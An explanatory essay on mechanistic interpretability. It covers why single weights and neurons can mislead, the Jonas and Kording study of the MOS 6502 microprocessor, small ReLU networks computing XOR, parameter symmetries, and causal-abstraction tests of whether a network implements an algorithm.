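# Reading Neural Networks: Single Weights and Activations Versus Features and Circuits

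## What weights, activations, features and circuits are

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the function gives good outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a likely next word for a sentence. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, and the largest have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers or more. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, in terms a person can follow.

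Anyone who has a network's files can print every number in it, run it on any input, record every intermediate result, and change any value to see what happens, but they can't read the network's algorithm directly from those numbers. Developers write only the training procedure. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Much of the field's work therefore goes into first deciding what units to describe a network in.

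### Inside a layer

A large part of most networks consists of one operation, repeated many times with different numbers. In its basic form it is

y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b)

Here x is the list of numbers (the vector) that enters the layer, and y is the vector that leaves it. W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and each entry in them is a *weight*, which sets how strongly one value affects another. The vector b holds constants that shift each sum up or down. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a nonlinear function that keeps each positive number and replaces each negative one with zero. Without it, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one, and stacking layers would gain nothing.

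Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. An *activation* is a value the network computes for one input. For example, a hidden unit might have weights 1 and −1 and no constant. The input (3, 1) gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the activation is 2. The input (1, 3) gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0. A hidden unit like this is called a *neuron*, and its activation is the value after the nonlinear function.

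Current language models are transformers, an architecture that alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text. The layer in the formula above is the other kind, an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. At each position the model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds its output back in:

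new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the vector for the original word or word fragment and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. The paper notes that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. At that ratio, a fairly small model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates has 5,120 neurons in each MLP layer, and about 13 million weights going in and out of them.

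Many recent models use a gated MLP layer, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two sums, one of them passed through the nonlinear function. The activation can then be negative as well as positive, and a negative activation reverses what the neuron adds to the stream. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) traces one such neuron that reaches +2.76 on one kind of input and −4.53 on another.

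### Coordinates and directions

The obvious way to read an activation vector is one entry at a time, and this can go wrong with as few as two entries. Suppose a layer records two properties of a sentence: A, how positive it is, and B, how formal it is. Suppose also that the layer records A along (1, 1), in equal amounts on both coordinates, and B along (1, −1). A sentence with A = 1 and B = 2 then produces

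1 · (1, 1) + 2 · (1, −1) = (3, −1)

The first coordinate, 3, is A + B, and the second, −1, is A − B, so neither number measures positivity or formality alone. Adding the coordinates and halving the result gives A, while subtracting the second from the first and halving gives B. Weighted combinations like these are *directions*, and the set of axes used to write the vector is a *basis*. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the same point coordinates of 2.83 and 1.41, which are B and A multiplied by the square root of two, so each coordinate now measures just one of the two properties.

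Whether the choice of axes matters depends on what comes next in the network, and it does not matter if only matrix multiplications follow. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if you multiply the vector by any invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, the two cancel. The model is identical but its coordinates are completely different, so there is no reason to expect any of the original coordinates to be special.

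A ReLU breaks the cancellation. Applied to (3, −1), it gives (3, 0), which changes the two properties to A = 1.5 and B = 1.5. Applied to the same point on the turned axes, (2.83, 1.41), it changes nothing, since both numbers are positive. Because the function acts along the axes, it matters which properties lie along them, and training may favour weights that put meaningful properties there. Researchers call such a set of axes a *privileged basis*, and Elhage, Hume and their co-authors typically reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. They also warn that a privileged basis encourages this alignment but doesn't guarantee it. One proposed reason the alignment can fail is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

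In theory, the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. No ReLU acts on the stream, and layers read from it and add to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream and all those matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

In practice, some coordinates of a transformer's activations behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters (weights and other trained numbers) and found that in a typical layer 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Randomly oriented features would have spread such values over many coordinates. When the researchers trained a version with a slightly simplified normalization step and randomly rotated the entire model, its prediction error changed by less than the usual difference between two training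 runs, so the model did not depend on those coordinates. They mainly suspected Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the stored coordinates as special. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supported this by showing that the effect disappeared when they trained small models with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such rescaling.

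In a broader test, reported in late 2026 in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues paired each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another and measured how well the pairs agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models, and the models' own axes also matched brain recordings and linguistic properties better than rotated axes did. The strict claim that coordinates are arbitrary therefore looks false, but a gap of 0.02 is far too small to show that the residual stream can be read one coordinate at a time.

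### The comparison with a compiled program

Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a neural network to a compiled program. A programmer who reverse-engineers software often has only the binary, a long run of machine instructions without variable names or comments. In this comparison, the network's parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. A neuron or a direction corresponds to a variable.

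Nobody can test a network on every possible image or sentence, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Programs have the same problem, and reverse engineers get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on all inputs, so researchers can use them in the same way if they can learn to read them.

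A weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so we can interpret it only if we know what both activations represent. Suppose the weight between two neurons is 0.8. If the earlier neuron responds to wheels and the later one to cars, the weight means that wheels count as evidence for a car. If we don't know what the neurons respond to, we know only that raising one number raises the other. Even the value 0.8 is partly arbitrary, because in a ReLU layer we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function the network computes.

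The variables x and y, in turn, get their meaning from what the program does with them. A reverse engineer has to guess what some variables represent, check whether the code then makes sense, and revise. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar cycle for networks, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

Olah concludes that splitting the activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task of the field. Some networks don't need this split, such as transformers with attention layers only, where one can describe the operations directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. In ordinary computers, memory is easier to split because processors operate on bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing per byte. Olah suggests that a privileged basis helps in a similar way with networks. But many neurons are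 *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if two neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The analogy is imperfect. Most binaries come from source code in which a programmer chose the variables, but a trained network has no source code and may not contain a clean set of variables to find.

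### What counts as a feature, and what a circuit is

These pieces are usually called *features*, but researchers disagree on what the term means. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which means anything that assigns a number to each input. Olah objected in a 2022 note that this definition is too broad, because it makes a detector for "car and cat" as good a feature as a detector for cars. A simple alternative is to define a feature as a property that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction. This fits the best-known examples but excludes anything people have no concept for. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, the system that predicts protein structures: if it had discovered some unknown chemical pattern, that pattern ought to count as a feature.

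Olah prefers to describe features as whatever independent units a representation splits into, but admits that this is fuzzy. The note also tentatively suggests that a feature is something a network would devote a neuron to if it had enough neurons. Elhage and colleagues had a version of that definition in mind when they wrote their 2022 paper, though they called it slightly circular. It is also awkward to apply because it refers to a larger network than the one being studied.

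Two definitions from 2026 are geometric. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, possibly a curved one, that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace as a feature and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. Even a direction picked at random qualifies under their definition, whereas under Barez's it would have to meet both conditions. Joshi and colleagues also find that researchers use the word for neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and the nodes of a circuit. In most of these uses, a feature is a unit into which researchers divide a network's activations, usually a direction that stands for one property of the input.

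A *circuit* is a part of the network, made of such units and the connections between them, that carries out a particular computation. *Zoom In* takes the nodes to be neurons or directions and the connections to be the weights between them. When the nodes are directions, the connection has to be calculated by multiplication. The two-coordinate example shows why this helps. Suppose the next layer has a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.5 on the two coordinates. Individually, the weights show that the neuron goes up with the first coordinate and down with the second. But property A lies along (1, 1), so it contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while B lies along (1, −1) and contributes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Before its nonlinear function is applied, the neuron's value therefore equals B (formality) and does not depend on A (positivity). For the vector (3, −1), that value is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, which is the amount of B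 in the vector.

In a transformer, multiplying the output matrix of one layer with the input matrix of a later one gives what Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors call "virtual weights", which link the two layers even when they are far apart. Other researchers use "circuit" for a coarser diagram whose nodes are whole attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) or entire MLP layers.

### Three claims

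This way of thinking commits its supporters to three claims:

- Single weights mislead, because a weight has no meaning apart from the values it connects.
- Single activations mislead, because a property may lie along a direction that no one coordinate measures, and one coordinate may mix several properties.
- Features and circuits do better.

The cases that test these claims range from a microprocessor to language models released in 2026. Engineers knew the right answer for the microprocessor in advance, but nobody knows it for the language models. The claim about activations is the most openly disputed, because some researchers argued in 2026 that the neurons of language models are mostly readable.

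A standard for "better" has to require more than a feature's activation correlating with some property. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations at a layer predict refusal, the information is present at that layer. Showing that those activations affect refusal requires changing them and seeing the refusals change, and even then there may be other routes to the same behaviour. *Zoom In* sets a similar test for circuits. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights are edited.

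More than one decomposition can pass tests like these. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes this point about sparse autoencoders, the most widely used tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. The features it finds are not the only way to decompose the activations, so two researchers could divide the same activations differently and both have evidence for their version.

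## A microprocessor with every transistor recorded

One way to check a method for reading complex systems is to use it on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip as if it were a brain. Because engineers know how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could compare each result with the right answer.

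Jonas and Kording had far better data than anyone has for a brain. The Visual6502 project had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how all 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they called the chip's behaviours. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was about a thousand times slower than the real chip and had no joystick. They recorded ten seconds of each game starting up.

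### How engineers describe the chip

A transistor in the 6502 is a switch that conducts when its input is high. A few transistors make a logic gate, such as a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Several gates make an adder, which adds two binary numbers. The adder is part of the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which works on numbers held in one-byte registers. A decoder turns each instruction into signals that switch the registers and the ALU on or off. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out.

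*The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013) traces one small part of the chip from its purpose down to the silicon. When a program uses bytes for signed numbers, each byte can hold a value from −128 to 127. The sum 80 + 80 does not fit and comes out as −96. The chip has an "overflow flag" to warn the program when this happens. Let A and B be the top bits of the two numbers, which are 1 for negative numbers, and let C be the carry into the top position. The flag V is then

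V = (not A and not B and C) or (A and B and not C)

The first half covers two positive numbers with a negative result, and the second covers two negative numbers with a positive result. For 80 + 80, A and B are 0 and C is 1, so V is 1. The chip computes this with three gates made of seven transistors. Two of the inputs to these gates come from gates that the ALU needs for other purposes.

### What the methods of neuroscience found

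Jonas and Kording first looked at the wiring alone. Many neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain, and this chip came with a perfect map. In the region that holds three of the registers, an algorithm grouped the transistors by their pattern of connections, much as neuroscientists sort neurons into cell types. One group contained the transistors that store state from one clock tick to the next. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. The groups reflected real differences in where transistors sat in larger circuits, but the transistors were all of one physical type. Nobody could tell from the grouping that the chip carries out instructions.

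They then broke the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain lesions. They forced a transistor's input high, so that it stayed switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games, and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

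A transistor that Donkey Kong needs and the other two games don't still performs a simple operation that any program can use. Nobody designed it for Donkey Kong, because the chip went on sale three years before the oldest of the three games came out. It is therefore wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic of lesion studies would suggest.

The overflow circuit shows how such a part could look specific to one game. If we force the last transistor in that circuit on, the chip will report an overflow after every addition. A game that never checks the overflow flag will run normally, but one that checks it before drawing its first frame may take the wrong branch and stop. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three that checked, the transistor would qualify as a Donkey Kong transistor until we tested a fourth game that also checked. The 1,565 transistors that seemed not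 to matter may still be needed. Some may serve instructions that these games don't use while starting up, and forcing a transistor on changes little if it is already on most of the time.

Jonas and Kording next computed tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how strongly a neuron responds to different stimuli. They counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared each transistor's recent spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clean peak at one brightness. The paper shows five of these transistors, and none is directly related to pixel brightness, although someone who saw only the curves might guess that they help set it. Jonas and Kording think the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs different code while the screen is brighter, a transistor's activity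 can follow the brightness without helping to produce it.

Activity averaged over regions of the chip was misleading in a similar way. It showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly indicated that the decoder affects the registers and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. For Pitfall, however, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the other registers, which certainly exists.

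The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once and comes closest to the search for features in neural networks. It approximated the chip's activity at each moment t as a sum of six fixed patterns:

activity(t) ≈ s₁(t) · p₁ + s₂(t) · p₂ + … + s₆(t) · p₆

Each pattern p is a direction in the space of transistor activities, and each strength s is zero or positive and varies over time. Jonas and Kording compared the six strengths with 25 known signals in the chip. One strength closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the opposite phase of the clock. A third tracked the signal that sets whether the chip reads from or writes to memory.

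The analysis recovered real variables of the chip from directions spread over thousands of transistors, which no tuning curve had done, but it showed almost nothing about how the chip processes data. Jonas and Kording could name the three variables only because they could compare them with a list of known signals. The analysis was also a fairly weak test of directions in general. They picked six patterns by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they point out that a sum of patterns cannot capture nonlinear dependencies or a hierarchy of parts.

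### Marr's three levels

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of the book *Vision*, gives a way to say what these results lack. A full understanding of an information-processing device, on this account, needs three levels of explanation:

- The computational level covers what the device computes and why.
- The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
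- The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Marr's example is a cash register. It computes sums because addition is the operation that fits how we expect prices to combine. For instance, the order of the items should not matter, and buying nothing should cost nothing. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits from right to left and carry. Its implementation might be gears or transistors. The levels are only loosely connected, since a child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm as the machine.

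For the overflow flag, the computational level is detecting signed sums that don't fit in a byte. The algorithm compares the two sign bits with the carry, and the implementation is the seven transistors. A lesion experiment links a physical part to a change in behaviour but skips the algorithm in between, so it can locate a part that a function depends on without explaining how the chip performs it. Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the gap between the two is "incredibly vast".

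Marr made this point before the experiment, writing that someone who records single elements inside an ordinary computer is unlikely to work out what any one of them is doing. He also argued that finding a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires only when a person sees their grandmother, would tell neuroscientists that the cell existed, but not why it existed or how the brain could build it from simpler cells. He thought someone who understood how the cell worked should be able to program one.

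*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, which applies lessons from neuroscience to neural networks, similarly distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. An experimenter shows that a part is relevant by changing it and seeing the behaviour change. To establish its role, the experimenter has to name the operation it performs and predict which other quantities will change and which won't. For the overflow transistor, the experimenter might predict that breaking it changes the flag but leaves the sum correct.

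*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) applies Marr's levels to language models and places weights and activations at the implementation level. Researchers study circuits in neural networks to try to get from that level to the algorithmic one.

### Objections to the experiment

Some neuroscientists at a workshop where Jonas presented the work called it an attack on a straw man. The games are indeed poor probes, because each one uses many parts of the chip at once and a failure could come from almost anywhere. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. They used games anyway because neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation. This justification is much weaker for artificial networks, because researchers choose every input and can train a small network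 on a single task.

Better experiments might also have succeeded where these failed. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the inputs of one transistor and watching its output, which would soon show that it is a switch. The same procedure would reveal gates in small groups of transistors and an adder in a larger group. One could then use the wiring diagram to assemble these modules into the engineers' description. The hard part is knowing where one module ends and the next begins. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

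Their result is therefore about particular methods, and it doesn't show that the chip is unreadable. The account of the overflow circuit uses the same reconstructed chip and concepts such as "gate" and "carry", which the neuroscience methods did not supply. People who have these concepts can interpret the 6502. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that if complete knowledge of the chip's 3,510 transistors resists interpretation, complete knowledge of a language model with 175 billion parameters can't fare better. Seol is more convincing in saying that the study had the data but lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs.

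### How far the lesson applies to neural networks

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski objected in the Science News article that a chip keeps its software separate from its hardware, while in a brain "the software is the hardware". A trained network is more like the brain, because its weights hold whatever it has learned and there is no separate program to load. One of the reasons for rejecting the Donkey Kong transistor therefore doesn't apply to networks: the 6502's designers had no particular game in mind, but training could produce a neuron that serves only one task. Even so, an experimenter who removes a neuron from a network, such as a language model, and sees only one task fail can't tell whether the neuron is specific to that task or does a general job that the other tests happened not to need.

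Sejnowski also pointed out that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, later parts of the model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect from removing a part therefore doesn't prove that the part was unimportant. A large effect can also mislead, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* illustrates with zebra finches. If researchers briefly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The song breaks down in the first case because the sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream.

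Studies of artificial networks directly support the warning about tuning curves. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews several studies in which the selectivity of single units was a poor guide to their importance, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Lindsay considers artificial networks a better test bed than a microprocessor, partly because their units resemble brain cells more closely than transistors do. Lindsay also sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows a trained network's algorithm in advance, because researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with finding it. Researchers studying a trained network have to judge an explanation by whether its predictions hold up in new experiments.

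The biggest difference may be that the 6502 has a short description to find. A small team designed it in modules, and students learn how such chips work in a course. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares noughts and crosses, where three rules are enough never to lose, with Go, where nobody has written a short set of rules for perfect play. A network that recognises photographs or plays Go well may also lack a short description. Other researchers had compressed image-recognition networks, but not easily below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were not readable.

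Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the training procedure, which fits in a few pages of code, may be much easier to understand than the network it produces. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, and propose testing it by whether people can use it to write a capable network directly, without training. Lindsay is more hopeful and thinks it reasonable to expect some description shorter than a full list of weights and activations, though it might not satisfy anyone.

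## A small network that computes XOR

A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through on paper, so any difficulty in reading it can't come from its size. The task here is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

XOR needs a hidden layer. Without one, the output would be a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) would then add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so would the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). For XOR, the first total must be 0 and the second must be 2, so no weights will work.

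### One hidden layer, three functions

Two ReLU neurons solve the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are 1. The neuron h₂ computes logical AND, so it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In that case the count is 2, and subtracting 2h₂ makes the output 0.

If we keep this hidden layer and change only the output weights, from (1, −2) to (1, −1), the network computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. With output weights (0, 1), it computes AND.

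| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ (XOR) | h₁ − h₂ (OR) | h₂ (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden weights and activations are the same in all three cases, so someone who recorded all of them, but not the output weights, couldn't tell which function the network computes. If we also add a constant to the output, the network can compute any of the eight logical functions that depend only on the number of 1s in the input, using this same hidden layer. It can't compute "x₁ but not x₂" with this layer, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations and later layers must give both inputs the same output.

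One network can also compute AND, OR and XOR at once, with h₂ playing a different role in each. The AND output copies h₂, the OR output uses it to correct a double count, and the XOR output uses it to cancel the count altogether. If an experimenter removes h₁ and tests only XOR and AND, XOR fails and AND still works, so h₁ looks like an "XOR neuron", much as some of the 6502's transistors looked specific to Donkey Kong. Testing OR would show that it also depends on h₁. In a large network, many later neurons use the output of the same weight matrix, which is one reason some researchers try to split weight matrices into parts that each do one job.

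### A different route to the same answers

Another network computes XOR without counting anything:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

One neuron responds only to (1, 0) and the other only to (0, 1), and the output adds their activations. We will call this the difference network and the earlier one the counting network.

The two networks give the same answers on all four logical inputs, so those answers can't show which method a network uses. The input (0.5, 0.5) distinguishes them, since the counting network gives 1 and the difference network gives 0. Removing a neuron also distinguishes them. Without h₂, the counting network gives 2 for (1, 1) but still gets the other three inputs right. Without either one of its neurons, the difference network still gets (1, 1) right but gets one of the two inputs that should give 1 wrong.

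### Changes to the weights that change nothing else

Two networks can also follow the same method with different weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe two changes that never affect the function of a fully connected ReLU network:

- Reordering: swap the neurons within a hidden layer, and move their weights and biases along with them.
- Scaling: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number a, and multiply its outgoing weights by 1/a.

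Scaling works because ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for any positive a. In the counting network, we could replace h₂ with ReLU(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) and change its output weight from −2 to −0.5. For (1, 1), the neuron's activation is then 4 instead of 1, but the output is still 0. A large weight or activation therefore doesn't show that a neuron matters more than its neighbours. The product of an incoming and an outgoing weight stays fixed, here at −2 (1 × −2 = 4 × −0.5).

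Reordering works for any nonlinear function f that acts on each neuron separately. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, prove this in one line. If P is the matrix that reorders the neurons and Pᵀ is the matrix that puts them back, then

W₂Pᵀ · f(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP · f(W₁x) = W₂ · f(W₁x)

For a layer of 5,120 neurons, the number of possible orders has more than 16,000 digits.

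Neuron order seems to explain much of why separately trained networks look so different. Averaging the weights of two such networks usually gives a network that performs poorly, but the average can perform well if researchers first reorder one network's neurons to match the other's. Lim and colleagues built networks whose neurons could not be interchanged, by fixing some weights at constant values in a different pattern for each neuron. Averaging pairs of these networks worked without any matching, and it worked better than averaging ordinary networks after matching.

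The third change is to insert an invertible matrix, such as a rotation, and its inverse between two linear maps, as in the residual stream. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show that this also works inside attention heads. A head calculates how strongly to connect two positions by multiplying a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other. Only the product of the query and key matrices affects the result, so a matrix inserted into one and its inverse inserted into the other cancel. The same is true of the two matrices that produce the head's output. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which leaves fewer matrices that cancel. We can also reorder the heads.

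The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers can also be reordered without changing the model's behaviour. Scaling is exact for ReLU but not for the smoother functions that many language models use instead. Gated layers allow a different exact scaling. A gated neuron multiplies two sums, one of which skips the nonlinear function. We can multiply that sum's weights by any number except zero and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number. If the number is negative, all the neuron's activations change sign. The gated neuron that reached +2.76 on one kind of input and −4.53 on another could therefore have reached −2.76 and +4.53 in a model with identical behaviour. The fact that the two kinds of input have opposite signs is meaningful, but which one is positive is arbitrary.

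Mathematicians have proved that some networks allow no other changes of this sort, and Zhao and colleagues list several of these results. Under known conditions, two networks that use tanh, a function symmetric around zero, and compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. Two-layer ReLU networks allow only reordering and scaling, apart from degenerate cases such as two neurons that switch on at the same boundary. The difference network is one such case, because both of its neurons switch at x₁ = x₂. For deeper ReLU networks, Grigsby and colleagues proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume allows only reordering and scaling.

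Other weight settings have extra freedom, called hidden symmetries. If a neuron never switches on, small changes to its weights have no effect. If two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together, the weight between them has no effect either. The AND version of the counting network also has this freedom, because the output weight of h₁ is 0 and so h₁'s incoming weights can be anything. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, the chance of having no hidden symmetries appeared to fall towards 0 with depth, and to rise towards 1 as the layers and the input grew wider together. These results are about fully connected networks, so they may not hold for transformers.

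All these changes are a problem for anyone who reads weights one by one, but an explanation such as "count the 1s and subtract twice the AND" stays the same however we reorder or rescale the neurons. A harder problem is that one network with fixed weights can have several explanations.

### How to test whether a network follows an algorithm

The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out its main idea: a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects.

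Researchers usually check this with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that are supposed to hold some variable. They then run it on another input, the base, but replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The share of base and source pairs on which the outputs agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

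We can compare the counting network with the algorithm "OR but not AND" by treating OR as true when h₁ is at least 1, AND as true when h₂ is 1, and the output as true when it is above 0.5. With base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), swapping h₂ gives 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as false. In the algorithm, OR stays true and AND becomes true, so the answer is also false. With base (1, 1) and source (0, 0), the same swap gives 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as true, and the algorithm also gives true. The outputs match for all 16 pairs, whichever of the two variables we swap, so the accuracy is 100%.

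A rival algorithm is "x₁ but not x₂, or x₂ but not x₁". It needs a variable that is true for (1, 0) and false for (0, 1), but the counting network's hidden activations are identical for these inputs, so no mapping from its hidden layer can provide one. The difference network has such a variable, but it cannot implement "OR but not AND", because its hidden neurons are zero for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). For these two networks, causal abstraction identifies the algorithm we built in.

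A variable can also need more than one neuron. In the difference network, the inputs are equal exactly when both neurons are zero, since either one alone can be zero when the inputs differ. An example network by Geiger and colleagues contains two copies of this pair, one to check whether x₁ = x₂ and one to check whether x₃ = x₄, and later neurons compare the results. When researchers trained a network on a similar task, they couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating the axes of a hidden layer, which means that the variables lay along directions that didn't line up with the neurons' own axes.

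### Counting the explanations of a trained network

Trained networks are less tidy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to enumerate possible explanations instead of searching for a single good one, and they did this in two ways.

They first looked for circuits by testing every subset of neurons and connections with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff above which its activation counts as 1. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

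They also started from algorithms. XOR can be written as 56 formulas of depth up to three using AND, OR and NOT. The researchers picked two by hand and searched for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each formula.

An explanation can therefore fail to be unique in four ways:

- Several circuits can reproduce the network's behaviour.
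- One circuit can have several readings.
- Several algorithms can pass the intervention test.
- One algorithm can fit the network in several places.

The totals make these explanations seem to disagree more than they do. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings. Some differ in substance. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer works as "A or B" with a cutoff of 0.777 and as "A but not B" with a cutoff of 0.987, where A and B are the values of two earlier neurons. But the 24 readings use only six sets of cutoffs, and the four readings in each set differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces.

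For example, a neuron is labeled "A or B" in one reading and "A" in another, where A means "not both inputs are 1" and B means "neither input is 1". The labels disagree only when A is false and B is true, which is impossible, because if neither input is 1 then they aren't both 1. The search for readings used only ordinary inputs, so it never tested that combination. An interchange intervention could create it by taking A from one input and B from another, which would show which label is right. Interventions also narrow the set of possible formulas. In this second network, only four of the 56 formulas had a valid mapping.

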